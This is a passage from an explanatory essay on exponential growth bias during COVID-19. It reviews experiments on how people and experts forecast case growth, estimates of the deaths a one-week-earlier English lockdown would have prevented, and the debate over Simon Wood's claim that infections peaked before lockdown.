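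These delays are hard to attribute to poor information. A stronger explanation is that ministers wanted to avoid the harm to businesses and schools, which they knew to expect after the first lockdown. Exponential growth bias may still have contributed, because growth was slower than in March. R was between about 1.2 and 1.5 in August and September, and Brooks-Pollock and colleagues describe cases as "only slowly creeping up". When growth is slow, a straight-line projection stays close to the real curve for longer, so a person relying on one can believe for longer that nothing urgent is happening.

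Scotland's government responded quickly and strictly to local outbreaks that autumn. Cases there grew more gradually, and it avoided a nationwide lockdown until the more transmissible Alpha variant arrived in the winter. There is no reason to think that Scottish ministers were less prone to exponential growth bias than English ones, so the difference probably had another cause.

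## 2020 to 2026: experiments on how people judged the spread of COVID-19

In March 2020, psychologists and economists were asking members of the public, students and professional epidemic modellers to forecast COVID-19 case numbers, though nobody recorded how many cases British ministers expected. Most of these experiments used real case counts, so they were closer to the decisions governments faced than the earlier work with abstract series and interest rates.

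### Guesses about the past week and the next fortnight

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans, run in the second half of March 2020, when confirmed US cases were doubling about every three days. In the first, participants guessed how many cases the country had on each day from 17 to 21 March. Their average guesses formed almost a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth over the period by 45.7%.

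These participants had a fair idea of the scale of the outbreak but underestimated how fast it was growing. If they had missed the news or thought the virus was harmless, they would probably have guessed too low on every day.

In the second study, randomly chosen participants first read three sentences explaining that many people wrongly imagine a steady increase, and that US cases were doubling every three days. Their guesses for the previous week curved upwards more than those of participants who had read nothing, but still fell short of the real curve.

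In the third study, all participants were told the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time, then forecast the number 15 days ahead. At that rate, cases would double five times, growing 32-fold. One group gave its forecast immediately. The other first wrote down estimates for four dates in between, three days apart, and its final forecasts were 173% higher.

Both groups had the same information, so a wrong growth rate does not explain the lower forecasts. Forecasting one year at a time had not helped in the 1970s, but forecasting in steps probably worked in 2020 because each step lasted exactly one doubling time, so participants only had to double the last number.

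Jäckle and Ettensperger repeated this third study with 124 political science students in Germany in November 2020 (*Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, 2021). They expected the bias to be harder to find in this group, because most of the students had recently studied exponential functions at school and all had lived through months of news about exponential growth. The researchers told the students that the United States had about 25,000 cases on 22 March and 50,000 on 25 March, and asked for the number on 9 April. Students who were also advised to double the number every three days, and given space to write down the steps, gave estimates 142% higher on average than the others'.

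Doubling 50,000 cases five times gives 1.6 million, but the United States had fewer than 500,000 confirmed cases on 9 April 2020 because growth had slowed. A student who answered 500,000 therefore miscalculated the doubling but forecast the number of confirmed cases very well. Teaching people to keep doubling corrects the arithmetic, but it can make a two-week forecast worse if they forget that behaviour and policy will change.

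Jäckle and Ettensperger also re-examined the American data and suspect that 10 to 15% of those respondents answered carelessly, often with implausibly large numbers. Such answers would raise the averages, so the typical American may have underestimated growth by more than the published averages show. If the first study had the same problem, careless answers could also explain some of the overestimates for the early days, when the true numbers were lowest.

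### From 974 cases to a million

On 25 and 26 March 2020, Schonger and Sele asked 227 people, almost all students at Swiss universities, to consider a hypothetical country with 974 cases. About half saw the daily growth rate as a percentage, and the others saw the doubling time. Both described the same growth, apart from rounding. Participants were not supposed to use a calculator, and the sample excluded students of mathematics, science and engineering. The most common subjects were law, medicine and architecture, so the participants resembled people who might later advise or run a government.

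| Question about the next 30 days | Correct answer | Median answer, given the daily growth | Median answer, given the doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with fast growth (26% a day, or doubling every 3 days) | about 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Cases with slow growth (9% a day, or doubling every 8 days) | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Cases avoided by changing from fast growth to slow | about 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 |

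When growth was fast, 90% of the students who saw percentages answered too low, compared with 67% of those who saw doubling times. Adding 26% of the original 974 cases every day for 30 days gives about 8,600, so the percentage group's median answer of 15,000 was far closer to linear growth than to the correct answer. The doubling-time group's median was 256,000, which is what 1,000 cases become after eight doublings, two fewer than the ten that fit into 30 days. Many of these students may have understood the process but stopped too soon or lost count.

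Describing growth as a doubling time rather than a daily rate changed people's answers more than earlier models of the bias would predict. Levy and Tasoff's formula, with their median accuracy of 0.6, gives about 78,000 cases for daily growth and 111,000 for doubling times, but people's actual answers differed 17-fold. People seem able to work through doublings in their heads, whereas few can raise 1.26 to the power of 30.

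Slow growth was easier to judge. When students knew that cases doubled every 8 days, only 41% answered too low, and the median answer was slightly above the correct one. People therefore don't always underestimate exponential growth, although *Microbial Primer*, an introduction to epidemic growth for microbiologists (King, Saad-Roy and colleagues, 2026), still describes them as consistently doing so.

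The third question in the table is closest to the decision a minister faces. Cutting daily growth by about two-thirds, from 26% to 9%, prevents nearly 99% of cases over 30 days. The median student who was given the growth rates as percentages thought it would prevent 8,600 cases, less than a hundredth of the true number. Schonger and Sele call this kind of underestimate "mitigation bias."

The students underestimated the benefit of slowing growth partly because their forecasts for fast growth were low, which left fewer cases to avoid. But most students also gave a smaller benefit than the difference between their own two forecasts. Among those who answered the question about slowing growth first, the typical estimate was 37% of that difference when growth was given as percentages and 14% when it was given as doubling times. Among those who made the two forecasts first, the figures were 69%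 and 81%.

The order of the questions was random, so writing down both forecasts probably made students more consistent. An official who has seen a good forecast of the epidemic without a measure could still make the same error when judging how much the measure would help. A second forecast, with the measure in place, would reduce that risk.

In another analysis of the experiment, *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (2020), Schonger and Sele report that the median student judged the benefit of slowing the spread correctly when asked about time gained instead of cases avoided. The arithmetic is much easier because it requires no compounding. The number of doublings stays the same and only their length changes. For example, if an outbreak that doubles every 3 days would reach a million cases in 30 days, a measure that slows the doubling to every 8 days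 delays that point to day 80, a gain of 50 days. Dutch students in the 1970s had also done well when asked when a falling series would reach a given level.

Knowing about the bias did little to prevent it. Between 83% and 91% of the Swiss students thought that most other participants had underestimated the answer to the fast-growth question, but most of them did too. Schonger and Sele compare this to an optical illusion, which people still see after learning that it is an illusion. They recommend calculating instead of trusting intuition, for example by dividing 72 by the percentage growth to get an approximate doubling time. For 26% daily growth, this gives 2.8 days, close to the correct 3.

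### Tables, graphs and logarithmic scales

Officials and the public usually see an epidemic as a series of past figures and have to work out the growth rate themselves. In *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures*, Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2020) tested how well 334 online participants in 43 countries could do this. Each person saw three weekly case totals from an unnamed country and predicted the next two. The totals came from Germany, the United States, France and Spain, and participants earned a small bonus for a prediction within 5% of the real number.

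In the later phase of those outbreaks, cases averaged about 4,200 in the third week, 17,450 in the fourth and 55,934 in the fifth. The median predictions were 9,500 for the fourth week and 18,000 for the fifth. Participants expected the weekly increases to get larger, which a linear extrapolation would not predict, but they greatly underestimated how much larger they would get.

Banerjee and colleagues measured the error as the share of growth that a person missed, on a logarithmic scale. The median was 42% for predictions one week ahead and 46% for two weeks ahead. Someone who misses 42% of the growth expects less than a fourfold rise when the actual rise is tenfold. The measure is nearly the same as θ in Stango and Zinman's model.

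Some of that error was probably unavoidable. The correct answers were the actual case counts from four epidemics, which rose partly because countries were testing more people. A participant who fitted a perfect exponential curve to three weekly totals could still have predicted too few cases. The 1975 experiment had a similar weakness.

That objection does not affect the comparison between tables and graphs, because all participants were predicting the same outbreaks. Banerjee and colleagues showed the three totals to some participants as numbers and to others as a graph, and those who saw numbers made smaller errors. Timmers and Wagenaar had found the same advantage for numbers more than 40 years earlier.

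Ordinary graphs make early growth look flat because the later numbers take up most of the vertical axis. Logarithmic graphs avoid this because each equal step up the axis multiplies the number by the same factor. Experiments with these graphs during the pandemic gave conflicting results. Hutzler and colleagues found that people made more accurate estimates with logarithmic graphs, but Romano and colleagues found that people had more trouble describing them and making predictions.

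Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, suspected that whether an ordinary or a logarithmic scale worked better depended on the task. They showed 95 Lithuanian students invented case counts for Spain, Finland and the Czech Republic on one of the two scales. When asked to read off a value, 86% of students were correct with the ordinary scale and 42% with the logarithmic one. Many read a point halfway between the logarithmic scale's marks for 100 and 1,000 as 500, when the answer was 300. But when asked whether Czech cases would grow like those in Spain or those in Finland, 96% were correct with the logarithmic scale and 60% with the ordinary one.

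This explains only part of the conflict, since Romano and colleagues had found that people shown the logarithmic scale made worse predictions as well as reading the graph less accurately. Even in the Lithuanian experiment, students using the logarithmic scale overestimated future cases when asked for a number. Overestimating may be the safer mistake for an official deciding whether to act, but doing so repeatedly would make later warnings less credible.

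Half of the students were studying computer science and half foreign languages. The computer science students were more confident, but at first they were no more accurate. After everyone had read two slides explaining the graph, the computer science students using the ordinary scale raised their average forecast from 414 to 615, close to the correct 640. The language students went from 282 to 406. The students answered the same questions about the same data twice, and no group repeated the test without the slides, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look at the graph.

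The more reliable ways to correct the bias are to state the doubling time, show the expected number at each doubling, and express a measure's benefit as time gained. These methods don't require the audience to understand logarithms, but they do need a correct growth rate, which Britain's advisers did not have until a few days before the lockdown. Before then, a clear table based on a doubling time of 5 or 6 days would have made the wrong forecast more persuasive.

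### Opinions, behaviour and politics

In both American studies that tried to correct the bias, people who received help supported social distancing more than those who did not. The p-values were 0.019 and 0.024, so differences at least that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if the help had no effect. Lammers and colleagues do not report how large the differences were. A p-value of 0.019 could reflect a gap of about half a standard deviation with 50 people in each group, or about 0.15 standard deviations with 500, which would be hard to notice in practice.

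In the German replication, help with the calculation raised approval of limits on meeting other people by about 0.8 points on a 10-point scale, or roughly 0.4 standard deviations. That is a respectable effect for a few lines of advice, but it would rarely turn an opponent into a supporter. Approval of closing restaurants, requiring masks and teaching partly online did not rise significantly.

The result for contact limits is also fragile. Jäckle and Ettensperger tested four measures, so a strict correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below 0.0125. Their two tests for contact limits gave 0.037 and 0.013. Both research teams asked for opinions immediately after the exercise, and neither checked whether any change in opinion lasted.

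It is also unclear whether better forecasts caused the change. In their third study, Lammers and colleagues found that the higher estimates statistically accounted for the greater support. But people who wrote down four rising numbers also spent longer thinking about a frightening outcome, and some may have guessed what the researchers wanted to hear.

Political outlook complicates any study that only compares people with more and less bias. In the first American study, conservatives underestimated the growth of the outbreak more than liberals did. President Trump was playing down the virus at the time, and conservatives may have had separate reasons to oppose restrictions. Politics could therefore explain a correlation between low forecasts and opposition to distancing, even if neither affected the other. Conservatives also overestimated cases in the first three days by more than liberals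 did, so they were not just choosing low numbers to dismiss the threat.

Random assignment spread conservatives and liberals across both groups, so politics does not explain the effect of the warning or the steps. In Germany, students further to the left supported contact limits more, but the effect of the help remained after the researchers controlled for political outlook.

The evidence on behaviour is weaker because it is correlational. Banerjee and colleagues asked participants about their precautions, such as washing their hands and wearing masks. Those who missed more of the growth reported taking slightly fewer precautions, but bias alone accounted for less than 1% of the variation in precautions. After controlling for factors including age, income and education, the difference in reported precautions between a perfect forecaster and someone who missed all of the growth was about a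 quarter of a standard deviation and only marginally significant. The researchers did not control for political outlook or check what participants actually did.

People with more bias were also more satisfied with their government's response, though this correlation was weak too. If the link is real, a public that expects slow growth will put less pressure on a government that acts slowly. Banerjee and colleagues do not claim that the bias caused either pattern.

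Experience of an outbreak did not reduce the bias in this sample. The median participant missed about 30% of the coming week's growth in countries with fewer than 100 cases, and 57% in countries with 1,000 or more. Keren found the opposite with inflation in Israel. The participants in each group of countries may have differed in other ways, and Banerjee and colleagues speculated that people in harder-hit countries were hoping the worst was over.

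Berg and colleagues registered a systematic review on exponential growth bias and infectious diseases, which could show how well these findings hold up. By February 2022 their search had found only 11 eligible studies, which they considered too different to combine in one statistical estimate. They planned to submit their results in June 2023, but no published result appears to exist as of December 2026. The evidence on behaviour still comes from a few small or online samples, most of them collected in the first months of the pandemic.

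### Experts and trained forecasters

In *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, McAndrew and Reich (2022) surveyed American specialists in modelling infectious diseases every week from mid-February to mid-May 2020. A total of 41 took part, about 19 in each survey, and McAndrew and Reich averaged their probabilities into a single forecast.

At the start of each week, the experts predicted how many confirmed cases the United States would have by the following Sunday. In the first four surveys, their combined forecast was on average 51% too low. If cases double every 3 days, they quadruple in the roughly 6 days between the survey and that Sunday. A forecast of half the true number therefore implies that cases only double in that time. This 6-day doubling time is about what British advisers were assuming in mid-March.

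The error therefore looks like exponential growth bias, but it could equally have come from assuming the wrong growth rate. The experts said they relied mainly on models and experience, and that intuition made up about a quarter of the typical forecast. They also had to guess how quickly testing would expand, because laboratories that had just received working tests were finding infections that had existed for weeks.

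In the remaining nine surveys the average error was 2.5%, but high and low forecasts can cancel out in that average. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) examined the forecasts that 18 of these experts made on 16 and 17 March. Their combined 80% range for 22 March was about 7,000 to 24,000 cases, but the actual number was 33,404. A week later the count reached 139,061, which was above the upper limit given by 15 of the 18 experts.

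On 9 March, the organisers began sending the experts feedback on their earlier predictions, and accuracy improved after that. The feedback may have helped, as it does for weather forecasters, but slower growth in April also made the task easier. An institution facing a new threat would get its first feedback only after a week or more, when a fast outbreak could already be five times as large.

The experts were much less accurate about the number of infections than about the growth of reported cases. They estimated that tests were finding between 6% and 16% of infections. Experts and models at the time produced estimates of infections in early March that were 100 to 1,000 times lower than most estimates modellers produced a year later. The later estimates are uncertain too, but an error of that size matters far more than a forecast of half the true number. The error came from a lack of tests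 and would have misled even a person with no exponential growth bias.

In April 2020, Recchia and colleagues compared experts with the public by asking 140 British epidemiologists, statisticians, modellers and clinicians, and 2,086 other people, to predict the state of the epidemic at the end of the year.

| Prediction for the UK by 31 December 2020 | Experts (median) | Public (median) | Outcome |
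|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 30,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 |
| Infections | 4 million | 250,000 | about 6.4 million |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections | 9.5 | 40 | about 12 |

The public thought the disease was more than three times as deadly as it was but expected it to infect very few people. Their mistake was therefore mainly to underestimate its spread, which fits exponential growth bias, though some may have been thinking only of confirmed cases. Even the quarter who were best with numbers expected only 800,000 infections.

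Experts did far better than the public on infections but only slightly better on deaths. The question is a poor test of whether people understand compounding, since Britain was already in lockdown and the total for the year depended on when ministers lifted restrictions and how they handled a second wave. It is a better test of confidence, because each person also gave a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer. For deaths, only 36% of the experts' ranges and 10% of the public's contained it.

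Experts sometimes overestimate epidemics. According to Recchia and colleagues, a review of forecasts for the 2014 Ebola epidemic found that four of seven best-case scenarios had more deaths than occurred. A general tendency to underestimate growth can't explain those forecasts, but overconfidence is consistent with the errors for both Ebola and COVID-19. Modellers who feared overestimating again after Ebola would have had a reason to give low forecasts for COVID-19, though none of these studies tested that.

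General forecasters who were not disease specialists had a similar record in the 2022 outbreak of mpox, a viral disease that had previously caused only much smaller outbreaks outside the countries where it was established. In *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak*, McAndrew, Majumder and colleagues (2024) collected 1,275 forecasts from 442 users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website. The questions included how many cases Europe, the United States and Canada would report by 1 July, and how many countries the virus would reach.

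Individual forecasters in the study by McAndrew and colleagues mostly guessed too low, and the value they thought most likely tended to stay close to the latest reported figure. Exponential growth bias could explain this, or the forecasters may have expected the outbreak to fade as earlier ones had. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right because they did not ask participants how they made their forecasts.

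The combined forecast was nevertheless better at predicting two to eight weeks ahead than three simple models, one assuming no change, one a linear trend and one a constant doubling time. One week ahead, the model that assumed no change did better than the forecasters. Some of the forecasters' success may also have come from the website's design, because it asked for several answers on a logarithmic scale. This stretched the forecasts towards very large numbers, perhaps further than people intended, and the true numbers turned out to be large. At the low end of the range, a week before the deadline, the combined forecast still gave a 10% chance that Canada would have 38 cases or fewer, when it already had 260.

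Combining human forecasts also worked fairly well for COVID-19. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* summarises two comparisons with mathematical models, one in Germany and Poland and one in the UK. Human forecasters tended to predict cases better than the models did and deaths worse, and this held when the researchers counted only self-declared experts.

For an institution deciding when to act, the range of outcomes in a forecast can be more useful than its central value. In mid-March 2020, when fewer than 100 Americans had died of COVID-19, the experts in McAndrew and Reich's survey gave a 66% chance of more than 100,000 deaths by the end of the year and a 46% chance of more than 250,000. The number by then was about 337,000. The researchers sent their results to state and federal health agencies each week. The experts' most likely number of cases for the next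 Sunday was too low, but the chance they gave of a very large death toll was already a strong reason for officials to act.

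## 2020 to 2026: estimates of what one week of delay cost

Soon after England locked down in March 2020, researchers began to estimate how many more people would have survived if the government had acted a week earlier. These are counterfactual estimates, meaning calculations of what would have happened if a measure had come earlier or later. Two well-known estimates for England are about 23,000 and 34,000 fewer deaths. However, the statistician Simon Wood and his colleagues argue that infections had probably stopped growing before the lockdown began.

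### Moving a lockdown in a model

To estimate the effect of a week's delay, researchers measure how fast cases grew before and after an intervention, then simulate the outbreak with the change in growth moved to an earlier date. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues, 2022) did this for England with a deliberately simple model. It used laboratory-confirmed cases from 3 March to 1 June 2020, mostly in hospital patients and health workers.

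During exponential growth, each day's new cases are a fixed share of the total so far, so a graph of new cases against total cases is a straight line. A bend in the line means the growth rate has changed. Arnold and colleagues looked for two bends, one for the advice to reduce contacts, which began on 17 March, and one for the lockdown, whose first full day was 24 March. They tested every pair of dates up to three weeks after the measures and kept the five pairs that best reproduced the real epidemic.

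New cases multiplied by about 1.21 a day until 20 to 23 March, by about 1.06 a day until 3 to 7 April, and by about 0.96 a day after that. The researchers then moved both changes in growth rate a week earlier and simulated the outbreak 100,000 times. The average number of confirmed cases by 1 June fell by 74%, from about 158,000 to 41,000. Moving the changes two weeks earlier reduced it by 93%, to about 10,500.

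Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same answers. Moving both measures forward by a week removes seven days of growth by a factor of 1.21 a day, and 1.21 to the power of 7 is 3.8. Every later stage of the outbreak is then 3.8 times smaller, a cut of 74%. Moving them forward by two weeks makes it 14.4 times smaller, a cut of 93%. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the early growth rate.

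Arnold and colleagues estimated that starting England's lockdown a week earlier would have shortened it from 69 days to 35. They assumed that the lockdown would end when new cases fell to about 636 a day, the number England actually had on 1 June. Cases were falling by only about 4% a day, and at that rate an outbreak takes about 33 days to shrink by a factor of 3.8. On this estimate, waiting a week gave people seven more days before the lockdown but made the lockdown about 34 days longer.

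To estimate deaths, the researchers multiplied the number of cases by the ratio of deaths to confirmed cases. This gave about 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June, or 21,000 counting only hospital deaths. They consider the hospital figure more reliable. Many of the other deaths were in care homes, where the virus spread partly because hospitals discharged infected patients and staff lacked protective equipment. An earlier lockdown would have done less to solve either problem.

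The published 95% range for the earlier start, about 30,000 to 51,000 cases, is probably too narrow. The simulation drew a new random growth factor for each day, so high and low days largely cancelled out. But an error in the estimated daily growth factor of 1.21 would affect every day in the same direction. The estimate's standard error was about 0.03 in the most likely versions of the model. If the error were twice that size, the true factor would be 1.15 or 1.27, and acting a week earlier would have cut cases by 62% or 81%.

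### China, the United States and Germany

In 2020 Shengjie Lai and colleagues simulated the spread of the virus between Chinese cities, using travel data from mobile phones. They estimated that China would have had 66% fewer cases by the end of February if it had introduced all its measures a week earlier. The estimated reduction was 86% for two weeks earlier and 95% for three.

Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman modelled the United States county by county, including travel between counties. According to Arnold and colleagues' summary of the study, acting one week earlier would have prevented 57% of reported infections and 54% of reported deaths by 3 May, and acting two weeks earlier would have prevented 89% of both.

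The American figures suggest that growth had slowed before the measures took effect. The estimated 57% cut from acting one week earlier would have made the outbreak 2.3 times smaller, and the 89% cut from acting two weeks earlier would have made it 9.1 times smaller. The second week therefore adds a further factor of 3.9. If cases had been growing at a constant rate, each week would have reduced the outbreak by about the same factor.

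Jonas Dehning and colleagues found a similar slowdown in Germany. They estimated a growth rate of about 0.30 per day in early March. It fell to 0.12 around 7 March, when officials were starting to cancel large events, and to 0.02 around 16 March, when schools and many shops closed. It dropped slightly below zero around 24 March, after a ban on most meetings outside the household.

In one week, infections multiply by about 8.2 at a growth rate of 0.30, by 2.3 at 0.12 and by 1.15 at 0.02. A government would therefore have done far more damage by postponing its first measure for a week than by postponing only its last.

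Dehning and colleagues built their model on the assumption that changes were likely near the dates of the three government announcements, so the match between dates and measures is weaker evidence than it looks. Another group of German statisticians, including Helmut Küchenhoff, found that infections in Germany peaked before the first lockdown. The two results are closer than they seem, because infections growing by only 2% a day are close to their peak.

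### Why the English estimates differ

The figure of 23,000 comes from a 2021 paper by Edward Knock and colleagues at Imperial College London. They fitted a model, divided by age group and region, to data on deaths, hospital occupancy, and virus and antibody tests. They estimated that a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave from 48,600 to 25,600 (95% range 15,900 to 38,400). The earlier lockdown could therefore have saved about 10,000 to 33,000 lives. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry cited the central estimate as a 48% reduction.

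| Country and researchers | What happens a week earlier | Estimated cut | Outbreak smaller by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, Lai and colleagues | All measures | 66% of cases | 2.9 |
| United States, Pei, Kandula and Shaman | All measures | 57% of reported infections | 2.3 |
| England, Arnold and colleagues | Advice to reduce contacts, and lockdown | 74% of confirmed cases | 3.8 |
| England, Knock and colleagues | Lockdown only | 48% of deaths | 1.9 |

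Arnold and colleagues estimate about 8,900 to 14,800 total deaths after an earlier start, a range that does not overlap with Knock and colleagues' range. Each range covers only the uncertainty within one model, not the possibility that the other group chose a better model or asked a more useful question.

In both scenarios England locks down on about 16 or 17 March. The scenarios differ mainly in the week before. Arnold and colleagues also move the advice to reduce contacts, so growth slows a week earlier than it really did, which removes a week of growth at the fastest rate. Knock and colleagues keep the actual timing of that slowdown, so their lockdown replaces the week from 16 to 23 March, when many people were already staying at home and growth had slowed.

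With Arnold and colleagues' growth factors, moving only the second bend a week earlier reduces total cases by about 40%. This is close to Knock and colleagues' 48%, even though the two models have little else in common. Most of the gap between the two English estimates therefore seems to come from the choice of which measures to move.

The estimate of 34,000 applies if the government had taken every step a week earlier, and the estimate of 23,000 applies if it had changed nothing before 16 March and then ordered people to stay at home. For the larger estimate, Arnold and colleagues also assume that government policy caused both changes in growth. If people reduced their contacts in mid-March because of news from Italy, ministers could not simply have brought that change forward.

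Growth in confirmed cases first slowed on 20 to 23 March, only three to six days after the prime minister's advice that everyone avoid unnecessary contact began. People who caught the virus typically took at least nine days to reach hospital, so the infections behind this slowdown probably date from about 11 to 14 March, before that advice. The government did tell people with symptoms to stay at home during those days, which may have contributed to the slowdown.

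Testing is another weak point. Arnold and colleagues chose their data because they thought the criteria and capacity for these tests had been fairly stable. But Wood, Wit and colleagues (2025), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, cite government figures showing that laboratory capacity rose from 1,500 tests a day on 11 March to more than 6,000 on 20 March. This increase may explain some of the apparent growth in cases, but probably not most of it. Growth by a factor of 1.21 a day means that cases doubled every 3.6 days, and the number of intensive care patients was growing at about the same rate, doubling every 3 to 4 days.

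Two other early estimates for the UK were close to Arnold and colleagues' result. John Dagpunar estimated 72% fewer deaths, a reduction of about 28,000, and Greg Dropkin estimated about 30,000 fewer deaths by 9 June. Both used standard epidemic models, so the agreement does not depend on Arnold and colleagues' method. But if they all overestimated growth just before the measures, they would also have overestimated the benefit.

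### Wood's objection

Wood had argued since May 2020 that infections in England were probably falling before the lockdown. He and his colleagues presented the fullest version of the argument to the Royal Statistical Society on 10 April 2025, and the society published it with dozens of replies.

Wood and colleagues point out that a common argument for lockdowns rests on a pattern that would appear even if lockdowns did nothing. In country after country, cases and deaths rose until the government ordered people to stay at home, and then fell. A lockdown is a last resort, so governments order one only while cases or deaths are still rising, and every wave ends eventually. Deaths also follow infections by weeks, so they can keep rising long after infections have started to fall.

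To find out when infections peaked, Wood and colleagues worked backwards from daily deaths. Deaths on any day come from infections on many earlier days. If E(yᵢ) is the expected number of deaths on day tᵢ, then:

E(yᵢ) = Σ exp{f(tᵢ − d)} × π(d)

Here π(d) is the probability that a fatal infection takes d days to kill, exp{f(tᵢ − d)} is the number of fatal infections d days before tᵢ, and Σ sums over all possible delays. The researchers derived π from data on more than 24,000 fatal cases and studies of the time from infection to symptoms. They then searched for the smooth curve f that best reproduced the recorded deaths. This procedure, called deconvolution, doesn't depend on how many people the country tested.

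In their distribution, half of fatal infections take more than 23 days to kill, and the most common delay is about 19 days. Deaths in English hospitals peaked on 8 April, 16 days after the prime minister announced the lockdown. This gap is shorter than the most common delay, which hints that infections peaked a few days before the announcement. The full calculation also puts the peak before the lockdown, with R below 1 by the time the lockdown began.

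REACT-2, a separate large survey of randomly chosen people in England, gave a similar result. Participants with antibodies reported when their symptoms had started. Moving those dates back by 5.8 days, the average time from infection to symptoms, gives an infection curve that peaks slightly earlier than the one based on deaths.

Wood and colleagues also applied their method to nine other European countries. Only Belgium's first lockdown and Italy's second coincided with the peak in infections. In the other waves, infections peaked before the lockdown or began to fall without one. The evidence on R is less striking, since R was clearly below 1 before the first lockdown only in England, Italy and the Netherlands, and was around 1 in most of the other countries.

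Wood and colleagues attribute other groups' opposite findings to how those groups built their models. In an influential Imperial College model, R could change only when government policy changed and had to stay constant during lockdown. Wood and colleagues think R should dip and then recover, because at first most infected people are at home, where they soon run out of relatives to infect, but later a growing share are key workers who still meet others. When they let R vary smoothly in the same model, infections peaked before the lockdown. They got the same result when they relaxed similar restrictions in an early version of Knock and colleagues' model.

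If Wood is right, people reduced their contacts before the government ordered them to, even though experiments have found that most people underestimate exponential growth. The news from Italian hospitals may have been frightening enough by mid-March that they did not need a forecast.

### The modellers' replies

Daniela De Angelis and Paul Birrell, members of a group that advises the government on modelling, and their colleague Joel Kandiah defended the view that infections were still rising just before the lockdown. Wood and colleagues had criticised an earlier model by De Angelis, Birrell and others because it held transmission constant until the lockdown, so it could only show infections rising until then. The three researchers therefore allowed transmission to change earlier, and their estimate of R fell before the lockdown but stayed well above 1.

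Much of the remaining disagreement came from π(d), the time from infection to death. When De Angelis and colleagues used Wood's version, their estimate of R fell sharply before the lockdown and was below 1 in London, though still above 1 for England as a whole. Wood and colleagues replied that the Cambridge group's version had no published source and implied that implausibly many people died within a day or two of their first symptoms. This criticism is serious because assuming a shorter delay between infection and death makes the estimated peak in infections later.

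Birrell and colleagues also tested Wood's method on a simulated outbreak in which infections peaked at the lockdown because transmission suddenly dropped. When they used the method to estimate the date of the peak from the simulated deaths, the estimate was four to five days too early. The deaths from each day's infections are spread over several weeks, and fitting a smooth curve to them can make a sudden drop look like a gradual one that starts too soon.

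Wood and colleagues replied that the uncertainty range for the simulated peak included the correct date. They also cited a newer version of the method that does not assume a smooth curve. It gave the same timing for the real epidemic, and its results were inconsistent with infections growing exponentially until the lockdown and then collapsing. The REACT-2 curve doesn't have this problem either, because it comes from people's own reports, though people may misremember when they fell ill or mistake another infection for COVID-19.

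The evidence favours Wood on the national peak, mainly because deaths and survey answers have different weaknesses but give similar dates. But an error of four or five days would erase most of the gap between the peak and the lockdown. London also had an unusually early epidemic and may dominate the national figures. When Birrell and colleagues applied Wood's method to each region, they found that R was clearly below 1 only in London. Elsewhere the method produced falling infections with an R above 1, a contradiction that suggests it can't date regional peaks very precisely.

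In another reply, *Johnson's contribution to the Discussion of 'Statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response'* (2025), Oliver Johnson, a mathematician at the University of Bristol, accepts Wood's dates but questions their importance. He points out that a faster decline saves lives even if infections are already falling. In early 2021, during another lockdown, deaths in England fell by about 28% a week, and 33,773 people died in the 100 days after the peak. If deaths had fallen by 10% a week, about 65,100 people would have died. The slower rate is hypothetical, but the example shows how much the death toll can depend on the rate of decline after a peak.

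Wood and colleagues largely agree. They wrote that lockdown almost certainly prevented some deaths in the first wave, and their curves show longer waves with several smaller peaks in Sweden and Switzerland when those countries did not lock down. Their main claim is that a lockdown was unnecessary to stop infections rising. They did not estimate how many people would have died if the lockdown had started on 16 March. In his reply to the paper, Dagpunar noted that a peak before the lockdown doesn't rule out a benefit from locking down even earlier.

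Hospitals had another reason to want a fast decline. Kevin Fong, Tim Cook and Charlotte Summers, three doctors who worked on the pandemic response, explained that patients without COVID-19 had occupied 83% of English intensive care beds in January 2020. Hospitals made room by moving staff and cancelling other treatment, so a longer wave would have harmed other patients. Wood and colleagues replied that this did not prove the measures were necessary or proportionate.

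De Angelis and colleagues also estimated that with no lockdown at all, England would have had 178,000 additional deaths (range 124,000 to 236,000), only about 2,700 of them in London. The estimate assumes that transmission would have stayed at its level just before the lockdown, however many people died. The highest Ebola forecasts of 2014 made a similar assumption and were far too high. An estimate for one week of delay is more reliable, because people have less time to change their behaviour.

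### Sweden

Sweden restricted gatherings and advised people to keep their distance, but never ordered them to stay at home. Wood and colleagues calculate that its infections still started to fall within a day or two of the UK's. They also mention an Imperial College forecast that about 35,000 people would die in Sweden's first wave if the whole population reduced its contacts without a full lockdown, but fewer than 6,000 people died.

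This is good evidence that a large voluntary change in behaviour, combined with milder restrictions, can stop a wave from growing. The forecast was about six times too high, which is a reason for caution about models of what people will do without an order.

De Angelis and colleagues questioned whether Sweden can fairly be compared with the UK, because the two differ in culture, health systems and how they record deaths. Sweden's neighbours resemble it more closely, and by the summer of 2020 Sweden had about five times as many deaths per person as Denmark and more than ten times as many as Norway. Both neighbours had closed schools and many businesses by mid-March, when they had few deaths. But the countries also differed in their winter holidays and number of infected travellers, so the timing of restrictions may not explain the whole difference.

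Denmark later had a larger second wave, which complicates the comparison. Wood and colleagues think this is consistent with strong early suppression postponing some infections. The English estimates have a related weakness because they count deaths only until 1 June or 1 July 2020. Some of the people an earlier lockdown would have saved that spring might have died the following winter. Others would have lived long enough to get a vaccine, though nobody could count on one in March 2020.

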